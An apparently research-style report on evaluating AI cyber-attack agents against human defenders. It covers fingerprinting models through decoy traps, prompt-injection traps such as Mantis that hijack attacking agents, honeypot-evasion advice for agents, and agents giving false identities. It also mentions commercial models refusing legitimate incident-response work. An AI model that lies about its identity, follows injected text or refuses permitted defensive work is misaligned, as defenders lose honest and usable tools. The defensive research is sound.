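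The researchers treat each possible interaction with a service as a gate. A login page is a gate, for example, and the name and password that the attacker enters are its inputs. Some gates tell attackers apart better than others, and the researchers define the discriminative power of a gate *g* as

$$\delta(g) = \mathbb{E}_{c \neq c'}\left[\mathrm{TV}\left(g(A_c),\, g(A_{c'})\right)\right]$$

Here *c* and *c′* are two different attacker configurations, each a model with its harness, and *g(A_c)* is the probability distribution over the inputs that configuration *c* gives. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart two such distributions are. It is 0 if both attackers behave identically and 1 if they never give the same input. 𝔼 is the average over all pairs of configurations.

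In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Qwen reused login details in 57% of runs, GPT-4o-mini in 49%, and Claude and Gemini in none. For a yes-or-no habit like this, the distance between two models is the difference between their rates. That distance is 0.57 between Qwen and Claude, 0.08 between Qwen and GPT-4o-mini, and 0 between Claude and Gemini. Averaging over all six pairs gives a discriminative power of 0.37.

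If two attackers are equally likely, the best possible guess after one observation is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two attackers' distributions. A defender who watches one run for this habit alone could tell Qwen from Claude 79% of the time, but could tell Qwen from GPT-4o-mini, whose habit is similar, only 54% of the time. Raising that 54% to 90% would take about 250 runs.

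To improve the odds, Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services whose gates have high discriminative power. They call them "shibboleth traps", after the biblical password whose pronunciation revealed the speaker's origin. One imitates a server that holds login keys for electrical substations. To obtain the keys, the agent must state which model it is and write several pieces of text, such as a log entry and a risk assessment. Another imitates an office that approves network changes.

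The researchers tested these two traps with 15 models on several harnesses, giving the agents seven goals. The table shows how often each method identified the right model.

| Evidence | Right model among 15 |
|---|---|
| The name the agent gave | 88–90% |
| The style of its writing | 36–54% |
| The name if it was usable, otherwise the style | 90–92% |
| Random guessing | 7% |

Most of the headline accuracy therefore comes from agents naming themselves when a service prompts them to. Identification from writing style alone is far more accurate than chance but wrong about half the time. Its accuracy also varies a lot between models. With results pooled across the traps, it identified Grok-4.6 in 81% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 21%.

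In about a third of runs, the agent gave at least one false name for itself, often that of a retired model. On the substation trap, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude. One Grok-4.6 agent contacted the server 123 times under 69 different strings. To identify the model, the researchers took the first properly formatted name that was not on a list of common false ones, which was correct in 89% of runs. A false name would be almost as useful as a true one to a human defender who only wants to know whether the attacker is an AI, because people rarely identify themselves as an outdated AI model.

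The researchers also told six models to give a false name whenever asked. The agents did so in 92% of these runs, and identification by name fell from 95% to 8%. Identification by style fell only from 81% to 77%. These style figures are higher than in the main test, probably because this experiment used fewer models and only one goal, and the classifier had already seen every model in the same setting. The test covered only false names, so it doesn't show how well identification by style would work against an attacker that also tried to disguise its writing.

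On a normal network, defenders depend on text that the attacker happens to leave, such as phishing e-mails and comments in scripts. ReliaQuest's *A Defender's Field Guide to Spotting AI in Attacks* lists stray formatting symbols and over-explained comments among the signs of AI. It warns that a single indicator rarely proves anything and that attackers will soon remove the obvious ones. AI-written text is also weak evidence that an AI is running the attack, because a human attacker can use AI to write an e-mail and do everything else by hand.

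### Habits of the harness

The harness sets how long a command may run and which parts of the result the model can read. Pasquini and colleagues built another trap to expose these settings. It imitates a system that installs software on many computers, and it deliberately takes 150 seconds to answer one request. Some harnesses cut the request off after a fixed time, while others leave it running and let the model work on something else. Some also hide part of a password before the model reads it, and the agent then tries to log in with the shortened version.

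The researchers wrote their rules before the test, after reading the source code of about twenty harnesses. Using these rules, they identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. Evidence that only the harness could have produced pointed to a single harness in just 44% of runs, and it was correct in all of them. In the other runs, the model could have produced the same traces itself, for example by setting its own time limit. Three of the six failures were short sessions of four to six requests. One model, Claude Opus 5, ran only on the Claude Code harness, so the identification in those runs may partly have relied on traces of the model rather than the harness.

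An analyst could spot a fixed time limit in ordinary connection logs, but only if some service is slow enough to reach it. Other traces of the harness, the software around the model, don't depend on slow services. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) ran three web agents on the same model, so that differences between them came from their harnesses. It recorded how each agent set up encrypted connections, formatted its web requests and behaved in the browser.

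Where the harness runs also affects what defenders can see. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, note that some malicious programs contact a language model while they run, which would be very unusual for most legitimate software. On an infected office computer, this traffic would be a clear sign of AI. But in a trial where the agent runs on its own machine outside the network, the defenders never see that traffic.

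### Agents that imitate known hacking groups

Security analysts have long identified attackers by their techniques. They compare an intrusion with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods and the groups known to use them. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents undermine this method. An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a well-resourced hacking group that often works for a state.

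The researchers instructed agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to behave like one of five such groups, using each group's public profile. For each group, the agents attacked two simulated networks, one of a company and one from a military exercise, and faced two different AI defenders on each, for 20 experiments in all. The agents compromised the company network every time. In those ten experiments, between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. The match was weakest for Lazarus, a North Korean group, and strongest for APT29, a Russian one.

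Balassone and colleagues conclude that someone could mistake the imitations for the real groups. They may be right, but the match alone doesn't establish this, because hacking groups share many techniques. A run that fits one profile at 60% might fit another nearly as well. A stronger test would score every run against all five profiles and have human analysts who took no part in the defence name the attacker.

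The start of each attack is more revealing. In all 20 experiments the agents scanned the network, looked for running services and tried to guess passwords, whichever group they were supposed to imitate. On the military network, where they made little progress, some guessed passwords more than 50,000 times. The groups' distinctive techniques appeared only later, and only on the company network. In 8 of the 10 experiments there, the agents also took over Velociraptor, the defenders' tool for managing computers, although none of the profiles included this step. The tool still had its preset login details on the range, so a human attacker might well have done the same.

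A defender who judges by technique alone can therefore make two opposite mistakes. She might recognise the known methods of a Russian group and conclude that the attackers are human, although an AI agent can copy those methods from a public web page. Or she might take a round of scanning and password guessing as proof of AI, although humans with the same tools often begin that way.

This does not necessarily conflict with *Trace*, which distinguished models by their commands almost every time, because the studies varied different things. *Trace* compared the exact commands of seven models, while Balassone and colleagues used one model throughout and grouped its commands into broad techniques. If a signature comes from the model, much of it should remain when the model's role changes. The identical openings fit this explanation, but they could equally come from the harness or the starting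 conditions, which also stayed the same.

Organisers cannot make the agent unfamiliar to defenders just by giving it a new persona. A team that has faced it as Lazarus may recognise its first hour of activity when it returns as APT29, so those runs would not measure first-encounter performance.

### Classifier accuracy and human accuracy

The 98% for *Trace* and the 90% and 92% for the shibboleth traps all come from tests in which every attacker was an AI, and the classifiers only had to identify which one. Lugoloobi and colleagues likewise assume that the website already knows its visitor is an agent. These percentages therefore don't measure how likely defenders are to recognise an AI attacker when they don't know the attacker's type. That likelihood also depends on how common AI attackers are.

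Suppose an analyst correctly recognises 90% of AI attacks and mistakes 10% of human attacks for AI. In a trial where half the attacks come from AI agents, 90% of her "AI" verdicts will be right. At a company where only 5% of attacks come from AI agents, only about a third of her "AI" verdicts will be right, even with the same error rates, because most of the attacks she labels "AI" will be human.

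Classifiers also learn from examples labelled with the right answer. In the shibboleth experiments, most models attacked each trap about 18 times on the main harnesses. Lugoloobi and colleagues needed up to 50 labelled sessions per model to come close to their best results. After four runs, a defender team has four examples, possibly all from the same agent. The analyst who noticed that an agent lists user accounts in an unusual order can't know whether other attackers do the same until she has seen some.

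Defenders also work under different conditions from a classifier. The classifier is given complete, tidy records, and its mistakes have no consequences. A defender has to pick the attacker's actions out of many false alarms while trying to stop the attack, and few live networks contain a trap that makes the intruder identify itself.

In some ways, though, people have the easier job. They can use a clue that nobody planned for, such as a strange comment in a script. They also often need to make a simpler distinction, such as whether last week's agent is back. That may be much easier than naming the agent, since the browsing classifier scored 0.97 on Wikipedia questions with only two candidate models and 0.78 with all 14. A defender can also use an attacker's habit without considering what kind of attacker has it. The analyst in the payroll example cut the agent off because of the account listing,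 and she would have done the same to a person. Researchers therefore have to ask defenders to guess the attacker's type to find out how often they recognise it.

### Updates to the model or harness

Developers often change models and harnesses, so a signature that defenders have learned may be out of date within months. How much of it remains useful depends on which layer it comes from and on what the developers changed.

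Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether classifiers could still identify six models from their timing and clicking patterns after a change of harness. The classifiers scored about 0.80 to 0.83 when they were trained and tested on the same harness. When the same models ran on a different one, the scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, roughly the level of random guessing. Training on both harnesses raised the scores to between 0.74 and 0.81. The patterns were thus specific to the combination of model and harness.

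Writing style seems to be a more stable trace. When Pasquini and colleagues tested their style classifier on a new harness, its performance fell by at most 4 percentage points, and with a new type of goal it fell by up to 9. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they had trained the classifier on two other harnesses, and this variety may have made it less sensitive to the harness. Still, it makes sense that prose depends mainly on the model, while the harness has more influence on pace and available actions.

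Replacing the model while keeping the harness should have the reverse effect. Time limits and password handling would stay the same, but the writing would change. A defender who relies on the time limits might then believe she is facing the old agent and apply lessons that no longer hold. Classifiers can make a similar mistake. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model for the browsing classifier to identify when the training data included examples of it. When the researchers left it out, the classifier was worse than chance at flagging it as unknown on three of the four sets of tasks.

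Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the signatures of attacking agents to be harder to establish than those of conventional attacks, and to stay useful for less time. This is a forecast, because they consider what these signatures look like to be an open research problem, but the harness results also suggest it.

Software can quickly learn to recognise an updated attacker. Once they had labelled sessions, Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained their classifier in about three seconds, and Pasquini and colleagues add a new model by storing a few of its runs. If the agent names itself, the software needs no earlier examples. In a small trial on the open internet, one of their traps identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 on DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which the researchers had tested.

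When an agent is updated, defenders have to relearn it through further runs, and they may not know that anything has changed. If the organisers update the agent between the third and fourth runs, a worse result for the defenders could mean that the new version is stronger or that it no longer does what they were watching for. Organisers can avoid this ambiguity by freezing the model, the harness and their settings for the whole trial. If they have to update one of them, they should treat the updated agent as a new attacker that the defenders may partly recognise.

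## What defenders do differently when they believe the attacker is an AI

Defenders may believe they face an AI because they recognise its traces or because the organisers told them. They then act on that belief, even if it is wrong. An AI agent's score can therefore differ from a human attacker's because the agent attacks differently or because the defenders respond to it differently.

### Separating the fact from the belief

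If the organisers announce every AI attacker and say nothing about the human ones, the attacker's type and the defenders' belief change together, and the scores cannot be used to tell which of them mattered. To separate them, the organisers have to randomise whether an AI or a human attacks each team and, independently, whether the briefing says the attacker is an AI or leaves the type out. This produces four groups. The invented percentages below show how often the attacker reaches its goal in each group.

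| Attacker | Defenders told nothing | Defenders told it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 60% | 48% |
| Human | 50% | 58% |

When teams are told nothing about the attacker, the agent's success rate is 10 percentage points higher than the human's, which is the effect of the attacker's type. Briefing teams to expect an AI lowers the agent's success rate by 12 points because they prepare for the right opponent, and raises the human's by 8 points because they prepare for the wrong one. A trial that announced every AI attacker but no human attackers would compare 48% with 50%, making the agent look slightly weaker than the human despite its 10-point lead when neither is announced.

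The briefing's effect depends on who is attacking, and the size of that dependence is the interaction:

$$(48 - 60) - (58 - 50) = -20 \text{ points}$$

Estimating this difference between two differences as precisely as either one alone requires twice as many runs, assuming the groups are the same size and have similar variation.

A briefing also differs from a belief. Some teams will guess the type without being told, and others will doubt what they hear. If the briefing raises the share of teams that believe in an AI from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and believing it changes the attacker's success by *B*, then

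$$\text{effect of briefing} = (p_1 - p_0) \times B$$

Suppose 40% of the teams facing the agent guess that it is an AI without being told, and 90% of the briefed teams believe the briefing. The briefing then changes the minds of half the teams, so a 12-point drop implies that the belief itself causes a 24-point drop. This calculation assumes that the briefing works only by changing what teams believe about the attacker's type, so it fails if the extra line also makes teams more alert to attacks in general.

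### The pilot study for Tularosa

The closest experiment to this design tested attackers rather than defenders. It separately varied whether a network contained decoys (fake machines meant to attract intruders) and whether the attackers were warned about deception.

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a case study in which a team of three professional attackers attacked a live research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, they didn't know the network contained decoys. They aimed 83% of their exploits at decoys, although these made up only 19% of the machines, and when an exploit failed they blamed their typing or their tools.

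Before the second attack, the researchers told the attacking team about the decoys and how well they had worked. The team became more cautious and switched from Windows XP machines to Windows 7 machines, but both groups included decoys, and the warning did not help the team tell the decoys from the real machines.

Before the third attack, the researchers told the attacking team that there were decoys, but had in fact removed them all. The team spent a lot of time searching for them, confidently labelled some real machines as decoys, and never concluded that there were none. Before the fourth, the researchers gave the team the decoy system's user guide. The team could then avoid setting off alerts, but only by going back to slower, older methods.

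These results suggest that a false belief can change behaviour as much as a true one. But the study had no control group and only one team, with the same members throughout. By the third attack they had already been fooled once and warned once, so their suspicion could have carried over from the earlier attacks rather than come from the new warning.

### Tularosa's four groups

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes an experiment with more than 130 professional attackers in four groups, with different people in each. Each attacker worked alone on a copy of the same simulated network, which had 50 real machines. In two of the groups, the network also had 50 decoys that answered scans almost exactly as real machines did, but nobody could break into them. The warning was a single sentence: "There may be deception on the network."

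*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the first day's results for 123 of the participants. The table includes EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing.

| Measure | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
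| Successful exploits reported, per person | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts on real machines, per person | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| People who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Valuable files taken | 180 | 63 | 60 | 31 |

Decoys slowed the attackers. People who faced decoys reported fewer successful exploits (p = .011), and all of them set off a decoy alert before reporting a break-in on a real machine.

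Among the attackers who faced decoys, those who had been warned touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, against 21 for the others (p = .035), and aimed a common attack tool at twice as many decoys. Yet only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who had not been warned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned attackers rushed to look for the deception. One warned attacker wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

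The group that was told of deception when there was none is the most useful for judging the effect of belief alone. Its members did worse than the control group on every measure in the table, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference. Four of 28 people took files, compared with 9 of 35 in the control group, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. Support for an effect comes from participants' written comments. One said the network "was filled with deception" and described spending most of the day on false trails.

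The researchers suspect that their simulated network was too tidy. It had few of the odd settings and careless users that people could mistake for traps in the pilot's live network. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. A simpler explanation is that a vague sentence has an effect too small to detect with groups of about 30 people.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys and a warning together had the greatest impact. This holds relative to the control group, but the evidence that the warning adds to the decoys' effect is mixed. The warning cut the average number of EternalBlue alerts by 2.03 when decoys were present and made almost no difference without them. The pattern reverses for reported exploits, where the warning cut the average by 3.6 without decoys but only 0.4 with them. The researchers also tested many measures and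 left out non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so readers cannot tell how many there were. Senft (2023), in *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, also finds decoys more effective when attackers know about them, but this is a reanalysis of the same experiment, not a replication.

A briefing may affect people's beliefs less than what they see on the network. In the questionnaires, participants' answers were scored from 1 (definitely no deception) to 5 (definitely deception). The decoys raised the average from 2.19 to 3.60 (p < .001). The increase with the warning, from 2.58 to 3.21, was not statistically significant (p = .125). Defenders who watch an agent for six hours may likewise form their own view of what it is, whatever their briefing said.

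The wording of a warning also matters. The pilot team knew there were decoys and slowed down, while the Tularosa participants heard that there might be deception and hurried to find it. Ferguson-Walter regrets the vagueness, because people understood "deception" in too many ways, and recommends defining such terms. "The attacker may use AI" is just as vague, since one defender could take it to mean a person with a chatbot and another a fully autonomous agent.

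### Four ways belief could change the defence

Tularosa makes it plausible that a warning changes behaviour, but provides little evidence about what defenders would do. Four changes are likely, and each could help or hurt the attacker.

| Defenders who expect an AI may | This lowers the attacker's score if | This raises the attacker's score if |
|---|---|---|
| Contain faster | The alert is real and they cut off the only way in | They cut off one machine and overlook a second foothold |
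| Rely on automated response | The attacker sets off a reliable alarm | The attacker does something no rule covers |
| Expect noise and errors | They connect odd traces that they would otherwise ignore | They overlook a quiet intruder or dismiss a real clue |
| Set traps for language models | An AI meets the trap before it reaches its target | Work on traps leaves a real weakness open |

The case for faster containment is that agents move quickly. *Context Bomb Canaries* (Cox, 2026) describes tests at Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, which are fake credentials and other bait that raise an alert when used. The best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and canaries gave defenders a head start of about 8 minutes.

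Suppose an analyst sees an alert that is real 20% of the time. Isolating the machine loses 6 points of work, and checking the alert first takes ten minutes. If she thinks a human intruder would do 10 points of damage in that time, waiting loses 2 points on average, so she checks. If she thinks an AI would do 50 points of damage, waiting loses 10 on average, so she isolates the machine immediately. If the attacker is actually human, she loses 6 points instead of the 2 she would have lost on average by checking. Isolating the machine still lowers the attacker's score, so a trial that counts only the attacker's goals would not measure the extra loss from her mistaken belief.

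Automation can nearly eliminate the delay. CounterCraft, another company that sells deception tools, reports that OpenAI recommended automating defence from discovering a weakness to repairing it, because human engineers cannot keep pace with an automated attacker. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested a decoy login connected to a system that blocks the intruder, in a laboratory setup on Google's cloud. The attacker's first refused request came no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began, and a legitimate user completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single measurement on a small test network.

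In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, the system automatically locked out a legitimate AI agent. The agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a planted one that looked leaked. Many organisations now run their own agents, so an automatic rule aimed at AI intruders could block useful software and lead defenders to switch the rule off.

AI tools can also fail defenders during an attack. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the responders first turned to commercial models. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that these models refused the work, so the responders switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. A team that plans to use AI to respond faster to an AI attacker might save no time if it has not tested its tools beforehand.

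In the same incident, the agents' scouting appeared as faint signals, each too weak to trigger an investigation by itself. Defenders who expected an AI to be loud and clumsy could have missed it. SANS also passes on the advice to prepare for large numbers of traces made up by an AI. That could keep a team from wasting time on fabricated evidence, but it also gives the team an excuse to ignore real evidence that doesn't fit.

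### Traps built for language models

The fourth change, setting traps, has the most evidence. An early example is Mantis, which Pasquini and colleagues describe in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024). It uses prompt injection, hiding text in the responses of decoy services so that the attacking agent reads it and takes it for an instruction. The text can send the agent off course or lead it to compromise the attacker's own computer. The trap fails if the agent recognises it, and Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can tell their agents to avoid known decoys. They also note that developers increasingly train models to resist these injections.

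Other traps work without hidden instructions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky) describes traps that exploit language models' limited memory and the way they break text into pieces, and that keep agents busy in loops. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentSnare, which leaves clues that lead the agent to an imitation computer. None of the agents tested against it broke into the real system in three attempts at each of 15 tasks.

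The largest set of results is Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026). Seven models attacked a cloud account in 773 runs, each allotted two hours. The account always contained ordinary canaries, and in some runs Tracebit added either one of nine kinds of trap or all nine. The traps included a slow password-recovery service, encrypted files that took work to crack, and a fake security report that listed the real targets as canaries.

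| Result | Ordinary canaries only | All nine traps added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Runs that reached an objective within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |

The fake report alone cut successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 among four of the models. Some agents stopped early because they believed the report.

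Stronger models resisted the traps better. With all nine in place, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, though it took 81 minutes on average instead of 9. A trial with an older model could therefore overstate how much a warning about AI would help defenders against the best current model. Tracebit also left out runs that ended in refusals, provider blocks or technical failures. It has an obvious interest in the outcome, and its *deception vs autonomous ai attackers* calls AI attackers "an existential threat" to the company.

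Booz Allen, a consultancy that promotes this kind of defence, reports that attacker success fell by a similar amount, more than 95%, under its strongest combination of deception and automatic controls.

These results don't show that traps are the best use of a defender's time. Ghifiardi tested an agent running on a small language model against three versions of the same small system, over 60 sessions. With a leaked key left in place, the agent stole the records in 20 of 20 sessions. It never succeeded when Ghifiardi removed the leak, so preventing the theft didn't require a trap. It also never succeeded when a canary key replaced the leaked one, and the system detected and blocked it in 19 of those 20 sessions.

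Where the decoys were placed also mattered. In two earlier sessions, a slightly larger model ignored every decoy beside the real leak and went straight for the records. A team that believes the attacker is an AI would probably do better to fix an open leak than to plant fake files next to it.

Attackers can adapt as well. *Rouxii* (Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without advice on how to recognise honeypots, which are decoy systems built to study or delay intruders. The agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases with the advice and 19% without it. The value of honeypots in a trial may therefore depend on what the people who built the agent's harness knew about them.

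A vaguer warning can have the opposite effect. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, hrbrmstr (2026) reports that when Tracebit repeated the Tularosa idea with AI attackers, just telling them decoys might be present sharply cut their success. A defender who expects an AI attacker could try posting a notice that the network contains decoys, even if it has none. This would help only if agents believe a notice they find on the network they are attacking, as opposed to a warning in their own instructions.

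### Do AI attackers fall for traps more than people do?

None of these tests included human attackers, so they don't show whether a trap works better against an AI than against a person. Unless it does, defenders should make the same decision about using it whoever is attacking.

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper by the security company Horizon3, reports that AI attackers fell for deception 78.5% of the time and people 37%. The figures come from *Honeyquest for LLMs*, a preprint by the company's researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 21 models the same 174 items, such as file listings and web server logs, and asked which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. They recorded 10,962 decisions, which matches three passes through the items by each model.

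The human figure comes from an earlier experiment, *Honeyquest* (2024), in which 47 people answered the questionnaire. The comparison therefore spans two separate studies, and nobody in either attacked a network. As hrbrmstr points out, each model answered in a single step, without tools or memory. Opening a suspicious file during an attack takes time and may raise an alarm, but marking one on a questionnaire has no such consequences.

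The models may also simply have marked more lines than people did. They chose 77.6% of the real weaknesses and 78.5% of the traps, compared with 44% and 37% for the human participants. People chose real weaknesses 7 percentage points more often than traps, while the models chose both about equally often. Much of the difference in how often they chose traps could come from the models' greater readiness to attack anything promising, rather than from a particular tendency to fall for traps.

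In the white paper, models that described something as a trap in their reasoning still attacked it 73% of the time. They took obvious bait, such as a file named for the passwords it contained, in 83% to 100% of cases. The researchers also found that traps drew human attention away from real weaknesses but had no reliable effect of this kind on the models. A team that expects an AI would therefore do better to use bait as an alarm than as a distraction. Obvious bait might fail against a human, so the choice depends on the team being right that the attacker is an AI.

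Horizon3 has a commercial interest in the subject, and the web page for *Hacking the Hackers* also advertises NodeZero, the company's product for finding and fixing weaknesses by attacking a customer's own network. This doesn't make the numbers wrong. However, a questionnaire score may not predict what an agent does in a live attack, since Ghifiardi's agent bypassed every decoy.

### Opponents labelled as machines

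Defenders may not act differently against an AI, even if there is evidence that they should. Economists and psychologists have tested how people react to a machine opponent, mostly in games about cooperation such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko et al., 2019) used nearly the same design as the invented trial above. People played the game repeatedly with a human or a bot, and the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the researchers told the partners they were playing with a bot. People's bias against the bots did not fade as they experienced the bots' cooperative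 play.

In nine experiments reported in *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus and colleagues (2021) found that people expected an AI partner to cooperate about as much as a human one but were more willing to take advantage of it.

Labelling an opponent as human or AI can change how people play even when the opponent's behaviour stays the same, and experience may not correct this. Organisers of defender trials therefore shouldn't assume that a misleading briefing stops mattering after a few runs. The direction of the effect doesn't carry over to those trials, because people in these games had to decide whether to be fair, whereas a defender already wants to beat the attacker and has no reason to treat a human intruder more kindly.

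In a security game, labeling the attacker as an AI would have to affect defenders' behavior mainly by changing what they expect the attacker to do. Aref and colleagues model such expectations with cognitive hierarchy theory, which ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason and assumes that each player picks the best reply to opponents who reason fewer steps ahead. Their model treats the human defender as one step ahead of the AI attacker.

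Telling defenders that the attacker is an AI could push them in opposite directions, depending on what they already think of AI. Suppose a defender can protect either a payroll server worth 10 points or a mail server worth 6. A simple attacker goes for payroll, while one who anticipates the defence goes for mail. A defender who thinks of AI as simple protects payroll, and loses 6 points if the attacker was thinking ahead. A defender who thinks of AI as cunning protects mail, and loses 10 points if the attacker was simple.

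No published experiment appears to have varied only what defenders believe about an attacker's type and measured how their defence changed. Aref and colleagues showed half of their players forecasts of the attack, but every player faced the same kind of learning program, and the researchers did not vary what they told players about the attacker's type. At the Standoff exercise, people and AI agents both attacked, but the organisers did not compare teams with different briefings.

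Part of the reason may be that it would take so many defenders. In the invented example, a briefing lowers the agent's success from 60% to 48%. Detecting that drop with 80% probability would take about 270 teams for each briefing if every team faced one run. Researchers could recruit that many individual players for an online game and script the attacker so that only the label changed. This game would show whether the label affects people's choices, but not how much it affects a professional team on a real network.

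## Crossover and counterbalanced schedules

Few organisers could recruit hundreds of professional teams, so most will want several runs from each team. In a crossover design, each defender team faces every attacker under comparison, one after another. Counterbalancing varies the order across teams so that each attacker appears equally often in each position. With an AI agent and a human attacker, a randomly chosen half of the teams face the agent first and the other half the human.

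In a counterbalanced schedule, both attackers meet new and practised defenders equally often, which cancels the effect of practice. The schedule doesn't always cancel carryover from one attacker to the next. If defenders learn more from the AI agent than from the human attacker, the comparison is still biased.

### A 10-point lead measured in three ways

Suppose an attacker's score is the percentage of milestones it reaches. The agent scores 60 against new defenders and the human attacker scores 50, so the agent's true lead is 10 points. The defenders' practice in the first run lowers the second attacker's score by 8 points. If the defenders faced the agent first, the human attacker's score drops another 6 points, perhaps because the agent broke into so many machines that the defenders learned more about their own network. Facing the human attacker first has no extra effect on the agent's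 score.

| Order | Agent's score | Human's score | Agent's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every team meets the agent first | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Every team meets the human first | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| Half the teams in each order | 56 | 43 | 13 |

A trial with only one order could more than double the agent's lead or almost hide it. Counterbalancing comes much closer, but it still overstates the lead by 3 points. To see why, it helps to write a score as a sum of separate effects:

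$$Y_{ij} = \mu + s_i + \pi_j + \tau_{a} + \lambda_{b} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *Y* is the attacker's score against team *i* in that team's *j*-th run, and *μ* is the overall average. The term *s* is the lasting effect of the team's skill, and *π* is the period effect, which here is practice. The term *τ* is the effect of the current attacker *a*, and *λ* is the carryover from the previous attacker *b*, which is zero in the first run. The term *ε* is chance variation.

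Subtracting a team's second score from its first removes *μ* and *s*, since neither changes between runs. With A for the agent and H for the human, the average difference among teams that meet the agent first is

$$d_A = (\tau_A - \tau_H) + (\pi_1 - \pi_2) - \lambda_A$$

and among teams that meet the human first it is

$$d_H = (\tau_H - \tau_A) + (\pi_1 - \pi_2) - \lambda_H$$

Practice appears in both expressions with the same sign, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Half of the result is the crossover estimate:

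$$\frac{d_A - d_H}{2} = (\tau_A - \tau_H) + \frac{\lambda_H - \lambda_A}{2}$$

In the example, *d_A* is 60 − 36 = 24 and *d_H* is 50 − 52 = −2, so the estimate is 26/2 = 13. The carryover terms are −6 for the agent and 0 for the human, and half of their difference is the 3-point bias. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive the same result without assuming that the attacker's effect or the carryover is equal for every participant. If meeting the human first also took 6 points off the agent's later score, the bias would cancel and the estimate would be 10. Counterbalancing therefore works only if carryover is equal, which, as *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) points out, nobody can verify in advance.

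No team meets the same attacker twice, so attacker-specific learning, which helps only against an attacker already met, cannot bias this schedule. The bias comes from lessons that also work against the other attacker. If two agents run on the same harness, defenders might learn a great deal about one by facing the other, but that would distort the comparison only if they learned more from one agent than from the other.

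In medicine, carryover typically makes a treatment's benefit look smaller. Bland's *Cross-over trials* discusses a trial of nicardipine in 20 patients with Raynaud's phenomenon, which causes attacks of poor circulation in the fingers. Patients who started on a placebo went from an average of 34.3 attacks to 22.3 on the drug. Those who started on the drug had 24.0 attacks and then 25.0 on the placebo, apparently because the drug was still working. The crossover estimate of the benefit is 6.5 attacks, against 10.3 from the first periods alone. A lingering drug makes the placebo look better, which shrinks the gap between them. When defenders learn from an AI agent's attacks, the human attacker looks worse and the gap widens. Researchers who are used to carryover causing underestimates could therefore mistake an overestimate for an underestimate.

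The bias might also go the other way. Vegas, Apa and Juristo (2016), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, warn that programmers who get stuck with an unfamiliar language may feel negative about the experiment and do worse in the next period. Defenders who have just lost badly to an agent might likewise put less effort into their next run, which would help the human attacker.

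The model also assumes that practice lowers every attacker's score by the same number of points, which cannot hold near the ends of the scale. An attacker that scores 5 against new defenders can't lose 8 points. The resulting difference between attackers would look like carryover, even if the defenders had learned the same amount from both.

Dropout can also bias a plain average if it is uneven between the two orders. If six teams with the agent first and two with the human first complete the trial, a plain average gives the agent a lead of 18.5 points, because the practice effect no longer cancels. The formula above still gives 13, since it averages within each order before combining the two. Liu and Zhang recommend a regression that lets the attacker's effect differ between periods and treats each participant's scores as related. This regression gives the same estimate as the formula.

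### How many teams a crossover saves

Differences between participants can hide a real effect. Bland describes an early trial in which 12 patients with angina recorded their attacks of chest pain on a drug and on a placebo. One patient had more than 300 attacks on each, while others had fewer than five. A test that ignored which results came from the same patient found no significant difference (p = .4). Yet 11 of the 12 had fewer attacks on the drug, and a test that compared each patient's results on the two treatments found a clear effect (p = .006).

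Defender teams also differ in skill, and a crossover removes the lasting part of that difference. The alternative is a parallel-group trial, in which each team faces only one attacker. Let *σ*² be the variance of scores, *ρ* the share of it that comes from stable differences between teams, and *N* the total number of teams. The variances of the estimated lead are then

$$\text{parallel groups: } \frac{4\sigma^2}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{crossover: } \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{N}$$

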